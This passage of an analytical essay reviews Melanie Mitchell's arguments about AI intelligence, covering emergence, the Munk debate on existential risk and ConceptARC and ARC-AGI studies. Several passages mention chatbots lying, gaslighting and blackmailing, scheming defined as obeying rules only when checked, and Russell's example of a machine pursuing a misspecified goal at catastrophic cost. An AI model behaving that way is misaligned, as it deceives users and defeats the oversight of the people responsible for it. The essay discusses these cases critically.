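Their main objection to calling LLMs intelligent rests on a further distinction between emergent capability and emergent intelligence. A calculator has many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but it cannot relate one to another or adapt one to a new purpose. On this account, LLMs may likewise do "more with more", covering more tasks by storing more solutions. Intelligence does more with less, using a few compact concepts to solve a broad range of problems with little effort. It often does so through analogy, which Mitchell has regarded as central to intelligence since her work on Copycat.

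The paper's example is the inverse-square law. Anything that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so its intensity falls in the same proportion. That one idea helps to describe gravity, electric forces and sound.

Krakauer and colleagues also cite an experiment on learning. Monkeys and people both learned by trial and error which symbols went together in two contexts, and similar patterns of activity formed in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People could also form the pattern within minutes of hearing an explanation. They note that nobody has shown an instruction causing this kind of reorganisation in an LLM. But a sentence in the prompt routinely changes how an LLM behaves, so the missing evidence concerns its internal structure.

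A weaker argument in the paper relies on work by Anthropic, whose researchers found that only an enormous causal graph could faithfully describe a model's mechanisms. But a complete account of a brain would also be enormous, and by the paper's own reasoning about fluids, a complicated mechanism can still have a simple higher-level description.

In a direct reply, *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that most human thinking would fail the same test. He cites an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which people first read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and sending small groups along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people found this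 solution without a hint. When the experimenters told people to use the story, between 76% and 100% produced at least a partial solution.

Expertise is also narrower than it looks. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that experts mostly accumulate patterns, and that a vast "archipelago" of specialised AI modules should therefore count as general intelligence.

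Kilov's evidence shows that Krakauer and colleagues compare LLMs with human thought at its best, but it does not make their distinction meaningless. He accepts the inverse-square law as a real case of emergent intelligence. A system that can apply an idea to a new field has an ability that a collection of specialists lacks, even if people do this only occasionally. But whether to reserve the word "intelligence" for that ability is a matter of choice.

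### What general intelligence would be

Mitchell has since conceded part of Kilov's point. She told Riley in March 2026 that people's intelligence is often not very general, and that its generality comes more from their social surroundings than from individual minds. This counts against the usual picture of AGI as a single machine that matches a single person. She had made a similar objection in her 2024 Science essay on AGI. People who forecast AGI, she argued, tend to treat intelligence as a quantity that a machine can keep gaining, whereas those who study minds find a mixture of general and specialised abilities suited to a particular way of life.

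AI companies often avoid the problem of definition by talking about jobs. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that benchmarks are also a poor guide to jobs, because a job is more than a list of separate tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. This is a good reason to distrust employment forecasts based only on test scores. However, a forecast that is wrong about jobs can still be right about AI's ability, because hospitals also have to consider liability, regulation and radiologists' other work.

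### The exchange with Stuart Russell

Mitchell has been more definite about superintelligence than the emergence paper. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a very capable machine could cause disaster by pursuing a badly specified goal. In his example, a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Mitchell responded that November in a New York Times article, "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'".

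The two later met on a podcast to debate whether the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the greatest existential risks people now face. According to a commentary on the episode, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a machine that did not understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction would not deserve to be called intelligent.

Her reply does not remove the danger. A machine that could use up the oxygen would be just as deadly if no one called it intelligent. It might also understand perfectly well what people wanted and pursue something else, as a swindler does. Russell's argument depends only on the machine being good at achieving goals, whether or not it has humanlike understanding.

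### The Munk debate

Mitchell defended her position before a larger audience on 22 June 2023, at a Munk Debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke against it. At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email, which put support at 64%. Mitchell and LeCun won under the debate's rules because opinion had moved their way, though by only three percentage points.

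The opponents of the motion also disagreed with each other. Karl von Wendt, who openly supported the other side, summarised their positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk?* (2023). According to him, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but expected people to keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it was impossible in the foreseeable future and expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. Mitchell's forecast already fails for mathematics, where AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026.

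In *Munk AI debate*, Steven Byrnes (2023), another supporter of the motion, complained that the speakers kept changing the subject. The motion mentioned neither a date nor a type of AI, yet they argued about how soon dangerous systems would arrive and whether LLMs would lead to them. He remarked that nobody would quarrel with the term "existential threat" if astronomers found a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123. Byrnes calls himself an "LLM-plateau-ist", yet he put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at above 50%. Someone can therefore share Mitchell's doubts about LLMs and still be far more worried than she is.

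Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that people can care about more than one problem, and that whether extinction deserves attention depends on how likely it is. In his view, a 10% chance would deserve attention regardless of other problems, while a negligible chance could be dismissed without the argument about distraction. He is right that Mitchell's argument assumes the risk is low, which is the point under debate, though he acknowledges that attention and research money are limited.

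The debate did little to settle the probability of existential risk. Readers of von Wendt's post could easily have mistaken a range of 10% to 50% for Bengio's estimate of that risk. Bengio clarified in a comment that the range referred to the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

In the same discussion, von Wendt suggested that Mitchell might be assuming a dangerous AI would need human-like consciousness. He thought it would need only a model of the world that includes itself, so that it could take its own position into account when planning. One commenter offered a better defence of the sceptics than the argument about intelligence: even if a highly capable machine could have any goal, how likely anyone is to build one with a disastrous goal is a separate question. Answering it requires evidence about real systems and their training, which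 Mitchell's doubts about understanding do not provide.

### Scheming, magic and metaphor

In 2025 the columnist Thomas Friedman called in the New York Times for the United States and China to cooperate on regulating AI before superintelligence arrives. Mitchell replied in September with a newsletter post, "Magical Thinking on AI". According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she objected to his claims that AI had taught itself new languages and that chatbots pursue hidden agendas. In her view, training data could explain both. The claim about languages is a popular version of the claim about emergence, and CSET criticises the television programme 60 Minutes for similarly describing AI systems as "teaching themselves skills".

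Training data convincingly explains the languages, since a model that answers in a language has very probably seen text in it. The same explanation is less reassuring for bad behaviour, because a chatbot that learned to mislead from human deception still misleads its users. Mitchell does not deny that such things happen. Her July 2025 column in Science was titled "Why AI chatbots lie to us", and she introduced it to her newsletter's readers under the heading "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing".

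She objects to the explanation people give. She told Riley that many people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and scheming, and that politicians believe them and make policy accordingly. The word "scheming" can suggest an inner life for which there is no evidence, but researchers can also use it for a pattern of behaviour, such as following the rules only when someone is checking. They can test for that pattern without deciding whether the system has intentions in the human sense.

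In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell argues that the choice of words has practical consequences. Some scholars compare AI to writing, libraries and markets, which give people access to knowledge that others have gathered. A government that thinks of AI as a tool might regulate it like a car or a medical device, while one that fears a rogue agent might limit the computing power available for training. These approaches differ less than they seem to, because regulators of medical devices also demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale.

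The library comparison also suits question-answering chatbots better than agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Mitchell uses other metaphors too. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* introduced her as someone who sees AI as a form of "alien intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with seeing it as a library.

### The abacus and the calculator

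Krakauer worries mainly about what AI does to the people who use it. He distinguishes tools that strengthen the mind from tools that compete with it. Someone who practises on an abacus eventually learns to calculate with an imagined one. A calculator gives the right answer but leaves its user no better at arithmetic, and perhaps worse. Maps and satellite navigation differ in much the same way. He fears that people will come to depend on AI for judgement as they now depend on calculators for sums.

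Mitchell has a similar fear, which she traces to Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of Eliza. She told Riley that his warnings from the 1960s and 1970s have come true, as people trust machines too much and hand over both control and thinking to them. LLMs can fall on either side of Krakauer's distinction, because a student can ask one to explain a proof or just to write it out. These harms do not depend on whether the machine understands anything, just as people can forget how to add by relying on a calculator that does not understand numbers. Russell and Bengio apply the same reasoning to much larger dangers.

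## What happened when AI models passed the tests

In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 88% of a set of 100 ARC puzzles at its most expensive setting. The best entry in that year's ARC competition had reached about 54% on another set of 100. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough". Mitchell's group already had a simpler collection of such puzzles, ConceptARC, and used it to test whether models like o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles or had found other rules that happened to give the right answers.

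### The rule behind each answer

*Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models on the 480 ConceptARC tasks. Each model had to state the rule as well as produce the finished grid. The team, which included Mitchell, then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captured the puzzle's concept, an "unintended" one fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and an "incorrect" one did not fit them. The team revised the paper in October 2026 but did not add newer models.

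When o3 received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, it solved 77.1% of the tasks on a single attempt, while people solved 73%. The human score is lower than the 91% from 2023 because it counts one guess instead of three.

o3 had overtaken people on this measure, but its rules were less humanlike. When o3 could also run Python code, it scored 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. Gemini's share was about the same as o3's and Claude's was 19%, though both solved fewer tasks. Beger and colleagues describe this as a gap between performance, the score on a test, and competence, the underlying ability the test is designed to measure.

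In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest shapes in a column. A participant described the rule in almost those words. Working from text, o3 wrote a rule to remove any object touching the topmost or bottommost non-empty row. This is the same idea expressed in terms of grid rows, and the team accepted it. In a puzzle about things above and below each other, o3 instead looked for the colour with the largest code number. The rule worked in both demonstrations because the colour that was out of place happened to have the higher number, but it would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

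A model's answer also does not always reflect the rule it states. Mitchell's newsletter post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes. Gemini's rule, which relied on numerical properties of the colour codes, fitted the demonstrations, but the grid Gemini produced was wrong. o3's rule did not fit the demonstrations, but o3 produced the right grid by chance.

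The pattern reversed when the tasks were presented as images, where scores understated how well the models had grasped the rules because they often misjudged the size of the grid. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but solved only 29.2%, and Gemini stated it in 23.5% but solved 5.8%. Strict marking similarly lowered Claude's score on text without tools, which rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format are accepted.

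### How firm the comparison is

The headline figures leave the size of the gap between people and o3 uncertain. Beger and colleagues could not classify 19% of the rules people gave for their correct answers, mostly because the rules were unclear or did not address the question. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the share of people's correct answers that rested on such rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, since 91% of the classified rules were intended. Nobody had collected rules for people's wrong answers.

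People also saw coloured pictures, while the models read digits. People given rows of digits might notice number patterns too, but the team did not test this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are arguing against inferring humanlike abstraction from a high score on digits, and that this inference fails however people would handle the same digits.

A model's stated rule also may not accurately describe how it produced its answer. With text input, o3's rule matched its own grid in 98% of cases, but this doesn't show that the model used the rule to produce the grid. When the team ran 48 tasks three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, though the overall proportions barely changed. The study therefore describes how often models rely on such rules, but it does not show that a model interprets any particular puzzle consistently.

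A small extra experiment did not rely on stated rules. The team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a later model. Its scores on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. Changing the symbols should not affect a solver that has grasped the rule, so part of the higher score came from familiarity with the digits. But GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles, so that familiarity does not explain most of its success.

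### Consistency in newer models

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using a program that generates new puzzles. They made 100 tasks for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts and gave each task ten test grids. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download but which lag behind the best commercial systems. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

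Getting ten out of ten grids right is a severe standard, since a solver with an independent 90% chance on each grid would meet it only 35% of the time. The study also has no human scores for comparison. The differences between concepts are more informative. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids about centres but 36% of those about "same and different", which require comparing objects.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity after it had read the examples. They compared a reference task with pairs of tasks, only one of which shared an operation with it, such as recolouring or moving an object. In the middle layers, activity for the task with the shared operation was closer to that for the reference task 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For tasks that shared a ConceptARC concept, the figure was 64%. The model had therefore grouped very different puzzles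 internally, though its grouping matched shared operations better than the designers' concepts. According to the Santa Fe paper on emergence, this kind of evidence was missing for most abilities. However, the evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the answers changed.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models could use a puzzle's rule in several ways. Besides solving an ordinary ARC puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, sort valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58% of tasks. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

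Some of this drop occurs because a model has to succeed five times. On 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed, five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one kind of test five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Much of what PotARCin detects is therefore ordinary unreliability. Stronger evidence comes from cases where a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got another test wrong. On the original ARC puzzles, only 21% of those wrong answers agreed with the model's own program, and the rest contradicted a rule the model had already stated correctly. People contradict themselves too, and without a formal human study it is hard to say how much worse the models are.

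### ARC-AGI-3

While Mitchell's group was probing the old puzzles, models were also passing new ones. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the ARC tests, describes it as combining exploration, memory, planning and the building of usable internal models. At the launch, the foundation reported that people could solve every environment but frontier models scored under 1%.

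By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The gap between Astra's two scores again makes it unclear how well performance reflects competence. The standard setup may have hidden an ability the model had, or the adapted one may have supplied part of what the test was meant to measure. Either way, these systems can now explore an unfamiliar environment.

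The survey predicted in March that the central question would be how AI solves such tests, rather than whether it would, and eight months later it already was. The new scores do not show what rules the models used, and neither does the rule study, because its main results come from models released in 2025.

### Better measurement or moved goalposts

A critic could say that Mitchell's group changed the test once machines had passed it. In 2023 Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that a solver that got most or all of a concept's tasks right was likely to have "a rich understanding of the concept". When o3 did better than people on those tasks, the group asked for more than correct answers.

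The record is more favourable to the group than this suggests. The 2023 experimenters had already asked people to describe the rule after each correct answer, and said they would analyse the descriptions later. The o3 model also fell short of the original standard on some types of task. With tools, it solved 93% of the tasks about centres but only 47% of those about cleaning up stray marks, where people scored 89%.

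A deeper objection is that judging rules by the designers' intentions can mean dismissing an ability because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this, which is one form of what Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call anthropocentric bias. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment, but "connected to the edge" is a good definition of "outside".

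Gemini's rule checks cells one at a time, so it would wrongly leave the middle of a thick magenta block in place. Researchers could find this flaw by testing the rule on a new grid with such a block, but not by noting that its wording is unhumanlike. Asking models for their rules therefore improves the measurement when the rules lead to predictions about new cases, as when number-based rules prompted the test with symbols. Researchers who count every unintended rule as a failure are measuring how closely a model resembles a person, which matters for working with people but is not the same as generality.

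### Clever Hans and jagged intelligence

Mitchell has responded to rising scores by asking for better experiments rather than harder tests. In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"* (2025), a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, she argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals. Babies and animals can't explain their thinking, and adults readily misread them.

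Her main example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face, or when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse was stopping in response to tiny signals that the questioner gave unintentionally. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a similar case in AI, in which a system that seemed good at reasoning about scientific diagrams could answer the questions without seeing the diagrams.

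She draws six principles from this work. Researchers should guard against seeing human qualities in machines, run control experiments to test rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate the mechanism behind a score, separate performance from competence, and study failures and publish negative results. She applies the same scepticism to psychology. A 2007 experiment seemed to show that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. Another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helpful scenes, and found that infants' choices depended on the bouncing. The original team disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

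In "Jagged Intelligence", published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Mitchell applies this outlook to the unevenness of AI's abilities. She argues that a person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but that this does not hold for LLMs. She cites Apple research in which models did much worse on school arithmetic problems after the researchers added irrelevant details. One problem asked how many kiwis a boy had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were rather small.

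She blames this jaggedness partly on how LLMs learn. People seek out information, act on the world and care about the results, while an LLM learns from text that others have written. In her March interview with Riley, she doubted that LLMs yet had world models. In the essay she concludes, slightly more cautiously, that any such models "are not like ours". Jagged results are good evidence for that weaker claim but poor evidence that LLMs have no world models at all, because a patchy model can still be useful. Specific failures also become outdated quickly, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so the case depends on whether new ones keep appearing.

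### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks.

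The proof passes Pfungst's test, as few benchmark results do. Nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis, so Claude could not have copied the solution from its training data or picked it up from a questioner who knew it. Alpöge guided the approach, though he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Mitchell had discussed AI mathematics with Quanta Magazine in a programme recorded by July, after an AI system solved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. She was willing to call a successful combination of two distant ideas creative. But she wondered how many wrong paths the system had followed, and compared it with a discovery program from decades earlier that produced hundreds of ideas, mostly junk, for a person to sort. She also repeated her 2021 argument that what is hard for people may be easy for machines, and the comparison with Deep Blue. That comparison has since weakened because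 LLMs have also improved rapidly at ARC-AGI-3, which people find easy.

The paper on emergence appeared before the proof, so applying its contrast between "more with more" and "more with less" to this case requires inference. There was no existing solution to store, so storing more solutions cannot fully explain the result. Seventeen million lines look like "more with more", but the second version was over 200 times shorter. Length is only a rough guide, because it depends on how much detail a formal proof spells out as well as on how many ideas it contains.

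A better test would be whether the ideas in the proof help with other problems with little extra work. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but that is closely related to the original problem. Claude's capability is no longer in doubt, but whether the proof also shows intelligence in the paper's sense depends on what mathematicians, or other AI systems, can do with its ideas.

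Two months before the proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Their argument resembles Mitchell's complaint about test scores, but it is more about the purpose of mathematics than how the machine works, since a correct proof can still leave people no wiser. Mitchell raised the same worry with Quanta, recalling that she had asked a panel at a conference on AI in science whether AI would contribute to human understanding of the world, and the reply was "Why should we care about that?"

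### Superior machines and the institute

In November 2026, Krakauer and Chris Kempes, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote about science in "Science After Super Intelligence", an essay in the magazine Nautilus. They grant for the sake of argument that machines are superior, which makes their case less vulnerable to the next benchmark result without committing them to a forecast. Krakauer's fear about lost skills would also still apply if machines were superior.

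Other people involved with the institute view AI more favourably. Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher who defends the view that LLMs understand, helped organise the institute's September working group on human-AI symbiosis. Google paid part of the cost. The company has an interest in how people see AI, but its funding is not evidence that it influenced the participants' conclusions.
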